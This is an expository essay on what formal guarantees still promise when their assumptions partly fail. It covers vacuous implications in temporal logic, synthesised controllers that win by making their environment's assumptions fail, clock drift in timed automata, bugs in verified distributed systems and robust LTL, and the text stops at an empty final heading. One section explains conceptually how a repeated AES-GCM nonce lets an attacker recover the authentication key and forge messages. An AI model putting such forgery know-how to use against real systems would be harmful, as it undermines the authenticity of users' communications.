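# What a formal guarantee still promises when its assumptions partly fail

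## What does a guarantee promise, and how can its assumptions partly fail?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will behave in a stated way as long as its environment meets stated conditions. The environment is everything outside the system, including its users, the hardware it runs on, the network and the weather. Computer scientists and control engineers prove such guarantees for chip designs, robots and groups of networked servers. Real environments seldom meet these conditions perfectly, so it matters in practice whether a slight departure makes the system lose a little of the promised behaviour or all of it.

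*Synthesizing Robust Systems*, by Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, gives a simple example. A server must accept up to 1000 requests per second and respond to each within 0.1 seconds. If 1001 requests arrive in one second, the server could shut down, drop the extra request, or answer late. All three responses satisfy the specification (the written statement of what the system must do), because it covers only seconds with at most 1000 requests. A server operator would tolerate a dropped request but not a shutdown, yet the specification allows both.

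### The form of a guarantee

The server's specification has the form A → G, "if A then G". A is the assumption, here that no more than 1000 requests arrive in any second, and G is the guarantee, here an answer within 0.1 seconds. An implication is false only when A holds and G fails, so the two-by-two table of outcomes in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) scores that case 0 and the other three 1. A server that crashes at the 1001st request in a second therefore scores the same as one that receives fewer requests and answers them all on time. Logicians call an implication vacuously true when its assumption is false.

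Designers usually make an assumption because no system could satisfy G in every environment. For example, a controller for a resource that two clients share must grant each request in the next step and never grant both clients at once. No controller can do this if both clients request the resource at the same moment, so the designer assumes that they never do.

A state records which input and output signals are true at one moment. A trace is the sequence of states in one run, which theorists usually treat as infinite. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of traces, can express A and G precisely. Its two most useful operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇. Two LTL properties of the shared resource are "always, not both grants" and "always, if client 1 makes a request, then eventually client 1 gets a grant".

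Those two examples are different kinds of property, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the now standard account of the difference. A safety property rules out something bad, such as granting both clients at once. Any trace that breaks it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the damage. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as every request getting a grant. No finite stretch of a run can break it, since the good thing may still happen later. The server's deadline is a safety property, even though it requires an answer, because once 0.1 seconds have passed without one, it is too late. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

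The distinction between safety and liveness assumptions matters for partial failure because an observer can count the moments at which a safety assumption fails, but can never observe a liveness assumption failing. As Bloem and colleagues point out, we may not have waited long enough for it to hold.

In reactive synthesis, a computer constructs a system from the formula A → G, so an engineer doesn't have to write the system by hand and then prove the formula about it. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, treat the task as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment picks the inputs, which are requests in the shared-resource example, and the system then picks the outputs, which are grants. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification, so a strategy that wins against every possible environment is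 a correct controller.

Synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas can take doubly exponential time, which for years put people off trying it on anything large. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted class of specifications that avoids this cost. Its core is the formula

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

where "always eventually p" amounts to "p recurs forever". If each of the m events on the left keeps recurring, each of the n events on the right must keep recurring too. The effort grows with m·n·N², where N is the number of states, and Bloem and colleagues could synthesise a realistic industrial bus controller this way. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, use a homelier example: a vacuum-cleaning robot must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. Practical GR(1) specifications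 also put safety conditions on both sides.

### Ways to fail a little

Environments break assumptions for ordinary reasons, such as operator errors, transmission errors and gaps in the specification. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn of a less obvious reason in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*: designers may pick an assumption because synthesis fails without it, rather than because it describes the place where the system will run. There is no particular reason to expect such an assumption to be true.

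Most failures are partial, and they can be partial in quite different respects:

- An assumption can fail by magnitude. A drone's controller comes with a proof for winds up to 15 metres per second, and a gust reaches 16.
- It can fail by count or duration. The proof needs a sensor reading at every step, and the sensor drops out twice, or goes dark for three seconds.
- It can fail by number of components. Proofs about fault-tolerant systems typically limit how many machines may fail at the same time, and Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, note that real systems sometimes exceed the limit. Something similar happens when the assumption is a list and only some items on it fail, as when two of the vacuum robot's ten doors stay shut for good.
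- It can fail by probability. If gusts follow a bell curve, no wind speed is the largest possible one, and any fixed limit has some chance of giving way. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, start from this difficulty. The classical theory needs a worst-case bound on the disturbance, so they develop a version for random disturbances that have no bound, and apply it to a two-legged robot walking over steps of random height.
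- It can be slightly wrong throughout. The proof treats the system's clocks as perfect, and every real clock drifts a little all the time. No moment of the run satisfies the assumption exactly.

This list sorts failures by how one would measure them, while other lists sort them by source. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) repeats a list of the second kind for computers that control physical machinery, with five headings: inputs and outputs, system parameters, real-time implementation, the unpredictable environment, and faults. Either way of sorting is fine, but we need a measure to ask how much a violation weakens the guarantee.

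### Degradation as a function

Suppose we have one measure of how far a run violates the assumption and another of how much guaranteed behaviour it loses. Let D(v) be the largest loss that the proof does not rule out in runs whose violation is at most v. Ordinary correctness means that D(0) = 0. The values of D(v) for v > 0 describe how much of the guarantee could be lost when the assumption partly fails.

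The invented numbers below show the shapes D can take. The violation is the number of seconds in an hour in which the server receives more than 1000 requests. The loss is the number of seconds in that hour for which prompt answers are no longer certain.

| Overloaded seconds | Void at once | Growing with the violation | Full up to a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3600 | 2 | 0 |
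| 3 | 3600 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3600 | 8 | 3600 |
| 30 | 3600 | 60 | 3600 |

A guarantee is brittle if it becomes void as soon as an assumption fails. The bare implication A → G is brittle in this way. If A rules out overload, one overloaded second makes A false, and the proof no longer excludes any behavior.

Engineers call it graceful degradation when the loss grows with the violation of the assumption and stays small while the violation is small. In the table, each overloaded second causes at most two seconds of lost service. Some definitions also require proportionality. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022), for example, adopts the requirement from control theory that departures from the assumption cause at most proportional violations of the guarantee.

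A threshold guarantee holds in full up to a stated violation size and promises nothing beyond it. Bloem and colleagues describe an example from synthesis, k-resilience, in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. A k-resilient system keeps all its guarantees if at most k violations occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover. With k = 3, a server keeps every guarantee through three overloaded seconds, but a fourth before it recovers can void them all. Whether this is better than a guarantee that weakens as violations grow depends on how often that fourth overloaded second occurs.

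A single curve doesn't show when the loss ends. In *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2013) require that a bounded disturbance have bounded effects and that the effects of a sporadic disturbance fade with time. If one overload made a server answer every later request slightly late, the server could meet the first requirement but would fail the second. Violations also can't always be ranked on one scale. Herlihy and Wing (1991) index a program's specifications by sets of constraints, with stricter specifications for stronger sets. If one run breaks constraint 1 and another breaks constraint 2, neither violation is necessarily larger.

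### When the proof stops applying, and when the system fails

The 3600 in the brittle column measures what the proof can no longer rule out. The server may well have kept answering promptly for the whole hour. A guarantee can be void without the system breaking, and the two problems call for different repairs.

Georgescu and colleagues, for example, describe a bus arbiter that shares an on-chip communication line between two components. It must eventually grant each component's requests, never grant both at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. Its proof assumes that it is always active. If it is inactive at the first step, the proof does not apply to any part of the run, although the controller may still work correctly. Georgescu and colleagues show that this assumption is stronger than necessary, because some controller can still meet every guarantee when "always active" is weakened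 to "always eventually active".

Bloem and colleagues give a similar example from flight control. The specification covers fewer than 100 planes arriving at once, but 101 arrive. The available resources would be enough for some arrangements of 101 planes, and in those cases a good system would serve them all normally, even though its specification no longer requires it to.

Controllers that satisfy A → G can behave differently after A is violated. *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, by Bloem and colleagues, compares three such controllers for the resource shared by two clients. If both clients request the resource at the same moment once, and the second client keeps requesting it afterwards, one controller makes errors forever, while the other two recover after finitely many. If requests keep colliding, one of those two grants neither client access, while the other still serves one client.

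*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of departures from its normal environment under which the system still has the desired property. Two designs that are both correct in the normal environment can differ in robustness, which gives a reason to prefer one of them.

Sometimes, however, the largest tolerable departure is zero. Engineers model systems with deadlines as timed automata, finite-state machines equipped with clocks. Swaminathan, Fränzle and Katoen describe a very small one in *The Surprising Robustness of (Closed) Timed Automata against Clock-Drift*. It has two clocks, x and y, which start together at 0. When x reads 2, both reset to 0. The system is unsafe if y ever reads more than 2. With perfect clocks, y always equals x, so it never passes 2 and the system is safe. If each clock can run fast or slow by a factor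 of up to 1 + ε, y may read as much as 2(1 + ε)² by the time x reads 2. For ε = 0.001 that is about 2.004, and it is more than 2 for every ε above zero, so any amount of drift can make the system unsafe.

No proof can show that this system is safe, because it does reach the unsafe state. The design needs a margin. If the unsafe states begin only at y = 3, the system stays safe for every ε below √1.5 − 1, or about 22%.

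I would not want to dismiss the example as a curiosity.

 

*Robust Safety of Timed Automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2008) explains that the problem is general because the usual theory gives a timed automaton infinitely precise clocks and instant reactions, while real hardware has digital clocks and some delay. The slightest change in timing can produce completely different behaviour, so a controller with a valid proof may have no correct implementation.

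Clock drift can also build up slowly in some automata, where each pass through a cycle adds a little error and an unsafe state becomes reachable only after very many passes. Swaminathan and colleagues show that a large class of systems that are safe with perfect clocks can tolerate some drift over any fixed number of steps. The tolerable drift may shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows, unless the clocks resynchronise regularly.

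### What counts as small

Judging how badly an assumption fails requires a measure, and the choice of measure can change which of two violations counts as worse. Suppose the server's limit is 1000 requests per second, and it receives 1001 requests per second for an hour on Monday and 3000 requests in a single second on Tuesday. Tuesday's violation is worse by peak load, at 2000 requests over the limit compared with Monday's one. Monday's is worse by duration, because it lasts 3600 times as long, and by total excess, at 3600 requests compared with 2000.

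The same difficulty arises with clocks. A clock that runs 0.1% fast has nearly the right rate, but after an hour it is 3.6 seconds ahead, and the gap keeps growing.

Violations of even the simplest assumption, "always a", can be measured in more than one way. In *Specification-Centered Robustness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues count the steps at which a is false, so a run in which a holds, fails, fails and holds again has an error of 2. Counting interruptions would give 1. They leave the choice to the user because how serious a fault is depends on the application. One missed step is probably harmless if a means that a sensor has reported, but it may be enough to cause a collision if a means that two trains are on different stretches of track.

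Liveness assumptions have no failed steps to count, so the same paper counts how many of the separate requirements fail. A vacuum robot with one door permanently shut therefore faces a violation of size 1, whether the door leads to a cupboard or to the hallway that connects every other room.

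## Why can one small lapse void a whole guarantee?

Much of the brittleness comes from the word "always". In logic, "if A then G" is equivalent to "not A, or G", and assumptions about an environment usually require some condition to hold at every moment. Let a be such a condition, for example "at most 1000 requests arrived in this second". The assumption is then □a, and its negation is ◇¬a, "at some moment a fails". So the specification □a → G means the same as

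◇¬a ∨ G

If a fails at any single moment, the left side is true. Suppose a server runs for thirty years and receives 1001 requests in one second of the last year. Its whole run satisfies the specification, even if the server never answered anyone.

Long lists of assumptions make this worse, because the whole list fails as soon as one item does. The vacuum-cleaning robot's specification has one assumption for each door. Krishna and colleagues point out that if a few doors stay shut for good, the robot satisfies its specification without visiting any room, even those it could still reach.

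In a GR(1) specification, one bad step permanently violates the safety assumptions, but the recurrence assumptions, which have the form □◇p ("p recurs forever"), still hold after any lapse that ends. A door that stays shut for a year and then starts opening regularly still opens infinitely often, so the robot must still visit every room.

### Protecting the past but not the future

A specification doesn't have to excuse failures that came before the lapse. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) require the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. For every n, if the environment has met the assumption through step n, the system must meet the guarantee through step n + 1.

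Suppose the assumption first fails at step 5. It held through step 4, so the guarantee must hold through step 5. Under the two readings, a system's failures are then judged as follows.

| When the guarantee fails | Plain A → G | One step longer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 only | satisfied | violated |
| Step 5 only | satisfied | violated |
| Step 6 only | satisfied | satisfied |
| Every step from 6 onwards | satisfied | satisfied |

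Under the stricter reading, the guarantee covers everything up to the lapse. After the lapse, this reading still doesn't distinguish between a server that drops one request and a server that shuts down permanently.

There is a decent reason for the guarantee to end at that point. Abadi and Lamport's main example is a queue that passes values to its neighbours through a handshake protocol. If a neighbour changes a signal when it shouldn't, real queue hardware can enter a metastable state, hovering between 0 and 1, and then behave unpredictably, so no designer could promise correct output in the next step. A designer might still be able to promise something about the thousandth step, when the hardware has probably settled, but the formula cannot express such a promise.

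The extra step also lets engineers combine proofs that depend on each other. For example, two processes might each copy the other's output, starting from 0. Each guarantees that its output is always 0, assuming the other's is too. Neither can be the first to fail, since it would then break its guarantee while its assumption still held, so both outputs stay at 0. This reasoning doesn't work for liveness, which requires that something eventually happens. If each process guarantees that its output will eventually be 1, assuming the other's will, they can copy zeros forever without either being the first to fail.

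If each component in a chain relies on the one before it, a failure at step n releases the next component from its guarantee at step n + 1, the one after that at step n + 2, and so on.

Abadi and Lamport observe that the plain implication and their stricter version still allow the same implementations. To exploit the difference, a system would have to fail first and rely on its environment to break the assumption later, which it can't predict. This argument fails if the system can cause the violation itself, as it often can in reactive synthesis.

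### Controllers that make their own assumptions fail

A synthesis algorithm may return any strategy that satisfies the formula, even a useless one. The simplest useless strategies stop working after an assumption is violated. The construction in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem and colleagues, fixes the controller's moves only for inputs that the safety assumptions allow. After any other input, the controller may produce any output and jump to any memory state. Later optimisation may choose whichever outputs and states make the circuit smallest. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, by Bloem and colleagues, warns that an arbiter built this way may ignore all future requests after two clients collide once.

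A controller can also win by making the assumption fail. The same paper compares this to a football coach who promises the owners a win as long as no player is injured, and then injures a player in the last few minutes.

The standard GR(1) algorithm looks for strategies that win by making an assumption fail, as well as those that reach the system's goals. It computes the set of states from which the system can win. A state qualifies if the system can either move closer to its next goal or stay forever among states in which some assumed event never happens. The algorithm treats both as wins, so a controller that blocks its environment is as valid a solution as one that reaches its goals.

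For the vacuum robot, this can mean standing next to a door forever to keep it from opening. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, show how this can result from two sensible assumptions, that the door opens again and again and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stays there forever, the two assumptions cannot both hold, and the robot no longer has to patrol.

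Real synthesis tools can produce controllers that meet their specification by making its assumption fail. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, gave the tool slugs a maze three cells wide and two high, with walls that block movement between the rows except in the middle column. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The proof assumes that a moving obstacle, actually another robot, keeps visiting the other two corners. A sensible robot would wait for the obstacle to pass and then go through the middle. The robot that slugs produced waits for the obstacle to go up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot never has to reach the upper left. If the obstacle is slow to start, the robot stops in the middle passage instead.

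Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that they commonly had this flaw, which lets a controller win by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it. A given tool may still produce a well-behaved controller from such a specification.

A lapse can matter more when the environment includes a person. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer imagine a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's own. Its specification requires little jitter as long as the pilot's commands are well behaved, but those commands depend partly on the stabiliser's forces. The stabiliser could therefore satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot to steer erratically, because the requirement no longer applies once the assumption about the pilot is broken.

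### Ruling such controllers out

The obvious repair is to edit the assumptions, for example by allowing the door to stay shut while the robot stands inside it. Ehlers and colleagues object that a specification can have many such loopholes and they are hard to find. An engineer who had to find them all by hand would lose much of the benefit of automatic synthesis.

*Strict realizability* requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if the environment later breaks a liveness assumption. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem and colleagues illustrate how this differs from the plain implication, using one input x and one output y. The environment must keep x true and make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and make y false infinitely often. No system can do both while x stays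 true. Under the plain implication, however, a controller can win by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks the system's safety guarantee at once, but it also means x and y are never equal, so the environment's liveness assumption fails. Under strict realizability no controller can win, and the designer learns that something is wrong with the specification.

This protection doesn't extend to liveness guarantees. Suppose a client must make infinitely many requests but can't make another until it has received a grant. If the arbiter must grant each request in the next step, strict realizability forces it to do so. If it only has to grant each request eventually, it can withhold the first grant forever. The client then can't make another request, which breaks the assumption of infinitely many requests, even though the arbiter never breaks a safety guarantee.

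*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a *well-separation check*, which tests for the loophole before synthesis. The checker removes all the system's initial and safety requirements, replaces its liveness goals with "false", a goal that nothing can achieve, and then solves the game as usual. If the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach, it must be doing so by forcing an assumption to fail. The tool can also reduce the assumptions to a minimal set that causes the problem. Since the check ignores the system's safety rules, it can presumably also flag a loophole that those rules would have closed.

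Conner and colleagues use the check only as a diagnostic in their software for building robot supervisors, the programs that choose a robot's next action. They also inspect each finished strategy, because a controller can exist and still be useless. Some of theirs entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal, and the software blocks deployment of any strategy confirmed to have this defect. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) leave the flawed specification unchanged and synthesise controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding, even when they could.

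Majumdar and colleagues build a similar requirement into the synthesis algorithm. After every finite stretch of a run, the environment must still have some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. A robot that waits briefly in the obstacle's corner can meet this requirement, but one that parks there forever fails it. In the maze, the algorithm produces the robot that takes turns. The requirement concerns the choices that remain open, which a single trace doesn't show. An obstacle that never returns to its corner may have been blocked or may have gone elsewhere, and the trace could be the same in both cases, so no extra LTL formula can express the requirement. The algorithm needs four nested fixed-point computations instead of the usual three, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

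*Obliging games* also require the system to leave the environment a way to meet its assumptions. But Majumdar and colleagues explain that these games are harder to win, because the system must achieve its own goal whether or not the environment meets those assumptions. The robot would have to visit every room even if the doors never open.

Cooperative synthesis aims for runs in which both sides succeed. The controllers that Ehlers and colleagues construct always have some continuation that satisfies the assumptions and the guarantees together. In GR(1), this has the same complexity as ordinary synthesis. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem and colleagues, goes further by ranking degrees of cooperation and constructing a controller that achieves the highest one available. In one example, an IT company promises to repair or replace a customer's broken computer, provided that every traffic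 blockade eventually clears. The company could fulfil the contract by blocking the road itself and doing nothing, but it would rank higher if it left the road clear and delivered a new computer. This more general procedure handles full LTL but can take doubly exponential time, which the same researchers considered too slow for robotics.

Even if the robot never sabotages its environment, the environment can fail by itself. If a door jams through no fault of an environmentally friendly robot, its specification no longer requires it to clean the other rooms. Krishna and colleagues note that the direct way of adding this requirement to an obliging game is doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, and they propose controllers that adapt to the doors that actually open. Another approach replaces the true-or-false implication with one that has five truth values, so that a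 small lapse excuses only a small failure.

### Systems with no tolerance at all

In the examples so far, the controllers could have done better, but their specifications didn't require it. Some systems, however, have no tolerance, like the timed automaton whose two clocks must never differ. Automata in which drift builds up from cycle to cycle are easier to misjudge, because they can seem to have plenty of margin.

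A machine alternates between two actions, P and Q, and has two clocks, x and y. It may perform P when x is at most 2, and P resets x to 0. It may perform Q when y is at least 2, and Q resets y to 0. The machine starts with x = 1 and y = 0, waiting to perform P, and it fails if y is 2 or more when P happens.

With perfect timing, P happens no later than when x = 2 and y = 1. Q happens no earlier than when y = 2, and x is at least 1 by then. The machine is then in a state no worse than its starting state, so y never exceeds 1 when P happens. The limit is 2, so the margin seems comfortable.

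If each timing test is off by 0.001, the first P can happen at x = 2.001, when y = 1.001. Q can follow at y = 1.999, when x is only 0.998. The next P can happen at y = 1.003. Each round adds 0.002 to the value of y at which P can happen, so the machine can fail at the 501st P. Making the clocks ten times more accurate only postpones the failure to the 5001st P.

Anuj Puri's *Dynamical Properties of Timed Automata* (1998) showed how to detect this. An ordinary checker divides the possible clock readings into finitely many regions, so that all readings in a region give the same results on the automaton's timing tests, and then finds which regions the automaton can reach. Puri's method also looks for cycles of regions in which every clock resets. If the set of reachable states touches such a cycle, even only at its edge, the method adds the whole cycle to the set, because tiny errors can carry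 a run from any point on the cycle to any other. In the example, the reachable state with y = 1 lies on the edge of a cycle that extends up to y = 2, so the method detects the failure.

The enlarged set contains every state the automaton can reach no matter how small the error is, as long as it is greater than zero. If the set contains no unsafe state, the automaton can tolerate some positive amount of drift. De Wulf and colleagues extended this analysis to automata with both drifting clocks and imprecise timing tests, and showed that the problem is in the same complexity class as the ordinary check with perfect clocks. Passing the check shows only that some tolerance exists, so the engineer still has to find out whether the hardware's clocks are accurate enough.

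### Where verified systems failed

Assumptions fail often enough in working software to make this a practical problem. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such failures in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three implementations of distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the verification.

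Fonseca and colleagues traced the bugs to violations of a wide range of assumptions on which the verified parts relied. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network. They spent more than eight months searching for errors in the verified protocols and found none, so the proofs seem to have worked wherever they applied.

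MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists what the proofs assumed. The operating system had to send packets correctly, the engineers had to use the verifier correctly, and the specification had to guarantee what its users needed. A specification could, for instance, leave it unclear whether the system may execute a request more than once. A proof can't reveal that problem because it only shows that the program matches the specification.

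Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the protocol bugs that others had reported in unverified ones. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods for the same money and effort. That seems right as a criticism of any claim that verification is worth its cost, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were. The study also can't be used to estimate how often these assumptions fail in daily use, since the researchers went looking for ways to break them.

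### One repeated number

Encryption allows a clean comparison because two designs can face exactly the same lapse. AES-GCM, which protects a large share of web traffic, encrypts each message using a secret key and a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. It is proven to provide confidentiality, meaning that eavesdroppers learn nothing about a message except its length, and authenticity, meaning that the receiver will detect any forgery. Both guarantees depend on no nonce ever repeating.

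Repeating a nonce damages confidentiality and authenticity very differently. AES-GCM encrypts a message by XORing it with a stream of pseudorandom bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. XORing with the same stream twice cancels it out, so if two messages under the same key share a nonce, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to obtain the XOR of the two messages. This can reveal a lot about those two messages, but nothing about the others.

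The loss of authenticity goes much further. To each message the sender attaches a tag

T = P(H) ⊕ m

where P is a polynomial whose coefficients come from the ciphertext, H is a secret value that stays the same as long as the key does, and m is a mask that depends on the key and the nonce. Two messages with the same nonce have the same mask, so

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = P₁(H) ⊕ P₂(H)

An attacker who has seen both messages knows everything in this equation except H, and can solve it to get a short list of candidates. Once the attacker has H, they can compute the mask of any intercepted message as m = T ⊕ P(H) and use it to attach a valid tag to a forged message. One repeated nonce therefore removes the guarantee of authenticity for as long as the key remains in use.

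In *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* (2016), Hanno Böck and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that use TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, and found 184 that repeated nonces, including some belonging to financial institutions. They also showed that an attacker could insert content of their choice into an affected connection. More than 70,000 other servers chose their nonces at random, which is safe only if each connection carries few enough messages. With 64 random bits, the chance of a repeat reaches about 39% after 2³² (roughly four billion) messages.

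Reusing a nonce does far less damage under misuse-resistant encryption, which Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton defined in 2006. One version, AES-GCM-SIV, computes a tag from the nonce and the entire message, then uses that tag to generate the stream of pseudorandom bits that encrypts the message. If two different messages share a nonce, their tags still differ (except with negligible probability), and so do their streams. The sender produces the same ciphertext twice only when the nonce and the message both repeat. An eavesdropper then learns that the two messages are equal, but authenticity still holds.

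So a programmer's single error can let an attacker forge messages under one design and reveal almost nothing under the other. Whether the second design protects enough depends on the messages. If every message is either "yes" or "no", learning which ones are equal may reveal most of a vote. The second design is also awkward for long streams, because the sender has to process the whole message before encrypting its first byte.

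## Can a logic say that a small lapse should cost little?

Let a again be "at most 1000 requests arrived this second", and let b be "the server answered promptly this second". After one overload, □a → □b is true whether the server answers late once or shuts down permanently. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, distinguish the two cases by changing the truth values instead of the formula. Their logic, rLTL, has one value for true and four for increasingly serious kinds of false. Engineers write the same formulas as before, with a dot on each temporal operator to mark the new reading, and don't have to supply costs or error counts.

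### Where the five values come from

"Always p" is true only if p holds at every step, but it can be false in many ways. Tabuada and Neider sort the possibilities by counting the steps at which p fails and the steps at which it holds, recording each count only as zero, finite or infinite. Only five of the nine combinations are possible, because a trace is infinite and so at least one of the counts must be too.

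| Steps where p fails | Steps where p holds | Value of "always p" |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 1111 |
| finitely many | infinitely many | 0111 |
| infinitely many | infinitely many | 0011 |
| infinitely many | finitely many | 0001 |
| all | none | 0000 |

The four digits are the ordinary LTL truth values of □p (p always holds), ◇□p (p holds from some point on), □◇p (p holds infinitely often) and ◇p (p holds at least once). Each formula implies the next, so every digit after a 1 is also a 1, and the values form a single ranking from 0000 up to 1111.

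The coarse counting is deliberate. Reordering the steps of a trace doesn't change whether "always p" is true, and changing how many times in a row a state repeats doesn't affect the truth of formulas built only from □ and ◇. Once we move all the failures next to each other, no such formula can distinguish two failures from two hundred.

### The operators

A plain fact such as a or b has the value 1111 if it holds at the current step and 0000 if it doesn't. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. The other operators work as follows.

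- **Always φ.** The first digit is 1 if φ's first digit is 1 at every step. The second is 1 if φ's second digit is 1 from some point on, the third if φ's third digit is 1 infinitely often, and the fourth if φ's fourth digit is 1 at least once.
- **Eventually φ.** This takes the highest value that φ has at any step. For a plain fact p, the result is always 1111 or 0000, because "eventually p" can fail only if p never holds.
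- **Not φ.** This is 0000 if φ is 1111, and 1111 otherwise, since the four lower values are all kinds of false.
- **φ implies ψ.** This is the largest value c for which the lower of c and φ is no higher than ψ.

Under the rule for implication, a small lapse excuses only a small failure. If the value of φ is no higher than that of ψ, φ → ψ gets the top value, 1111. Otherwise it gets the value of ψ. A specification A → G therefore gets 1111 exactly when the system violates its guarantee G no more severely than the environment violates its assumption A. Otherwise it gets the value of G, which shows how much of the guarantee survives.

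Here are four traces for □a → □b.

| What happens | □a | □b | LTL verdict | rLTL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overload, one late second | 1111 | 0111 | false | 0111 |
| One overload, one late second | 0111 | 0111 | true | 1111 |
| One overload, then late every other second forever | 0111 | 0011 | true | 0011 |
| Prompt at first, then one overload and never prompt again | 0111 | 0001 | true | 0001 |

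Only the first server, which was late once, fails under LTL. Under rLTL, that server ranks above the last two, and the permanent shutdown ranks lowest.

When □a → □b has the value 1111 in rLTL, four LTL implications hold: □a → □b, ◇□a → ◇□b, □◇a → □◇b and ◇a → ◇b. Tabuada and Neider show how to translate any rLTL formula into four LTL formulas, one per digit, so rLTL can't express anything that LTL can't. An engineer could write all four implications in LTL by hand, but with rLTL doesn't have to work out the weaker versions.

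### The cost of checking

A model checker compares a model of the system with an automaton built from the formula. If the formula has n distinct subformulas, the usual LTL automaton has up to about 2ⁿ states, and Tabuada and Neider's has up to 5ⁿ + 4. The formula □a → □b has five subformulas, so the bounds are 32 and 3129. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time, as it does for LTL. Synthesis also assumes an adversarial environment, and later researchers have designed strategies that take advantage of a less adversarial one.

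Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021), in *Being correct is not enough*, found a large class of formulas that take less computation to check. The bound falls to the order of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ·3ᵏ states, where k counts the subformulas that begin with "always" or are built with a related operator, "release". This is never more than 3ⁿ, and for □a → □b it comes to 72. The checker tests the four digits separately, starting with the weakest condition, and stops at the first that fails. A formula in this class may have one unrestricted implication at its outermost level, but the left side of any inner implication cannot contain "always" or "release". More than 95% of the formulas in the Büchi Store, an open collection of LTL formulas, meet this condition.

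In 24 runs on models of an automated air traffic control system, rLTL checks took 66.3 seconds on average and LTL checks took 26.3. The slowest rLTL run took 726.8 seconds, and the slowest LTL run took 291.0. A slowdown of about two and a half times seems modest in exchange for a verdict that isn't vacuous.

Anevlavis and colleagues also checked a model of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The specification assumes that power and hydraulic supply are always normal, and guarantees that the brakes never act on a rolling wheel unless the pilot has pressed the pedal. They added a fault that made the pedal sensor miss presses periodically, and let the power or hydraulics fail finitely many times. In LTL, the assumption and the guarantee were both false, so the implication was true. In rLTL, the implication had the value 0011, because the assumption held from some point on while the guarantee kept failing.

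Anevlavis and colleagues then computed values for 160 specifications from a verification competition, of which 86 were true and 74 false. Of the false ones, 70 had a form that can take intermediate values. Among those 70, 22 scored 0111, 41 scored 0011, 7 scored 0001 and none scored 0000. They conclude that a false specification rarely fails catastrophically.

That may be too generous, because a system can sometimes score 0011 easily. A common requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer, □(r → ◇g). Tabuada and Neider consider it a strength of the logic that the lower digits of this formula match well-known fairness conditions. The third digit is weak fairness, which requires answers to recur forever if requests are present at every step from some point on. But a server that stops answering permanently still meets that condition if there are infinitely many moments without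 a request, since r → ◇g is trivially true at each of them, and so it scores 0011. The competition's specifications follow standard patterns that include this one, so some of the 41 may be failures of this kind.

The five values also work for computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas describe all the futures that branch from a state. "On every path" takes the lowest value over the paths, and "on some path" takes the highest. "On every path, always p" then has a value of at least 0111 if p fails only finitely often on each path. Ordinary CTL can't express that condition, so the extra values make the logic more expressive, which they don't do for LTL. Model checking has the same asymptotic complexity as for ordinary CTL.

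### Monitoring a running system

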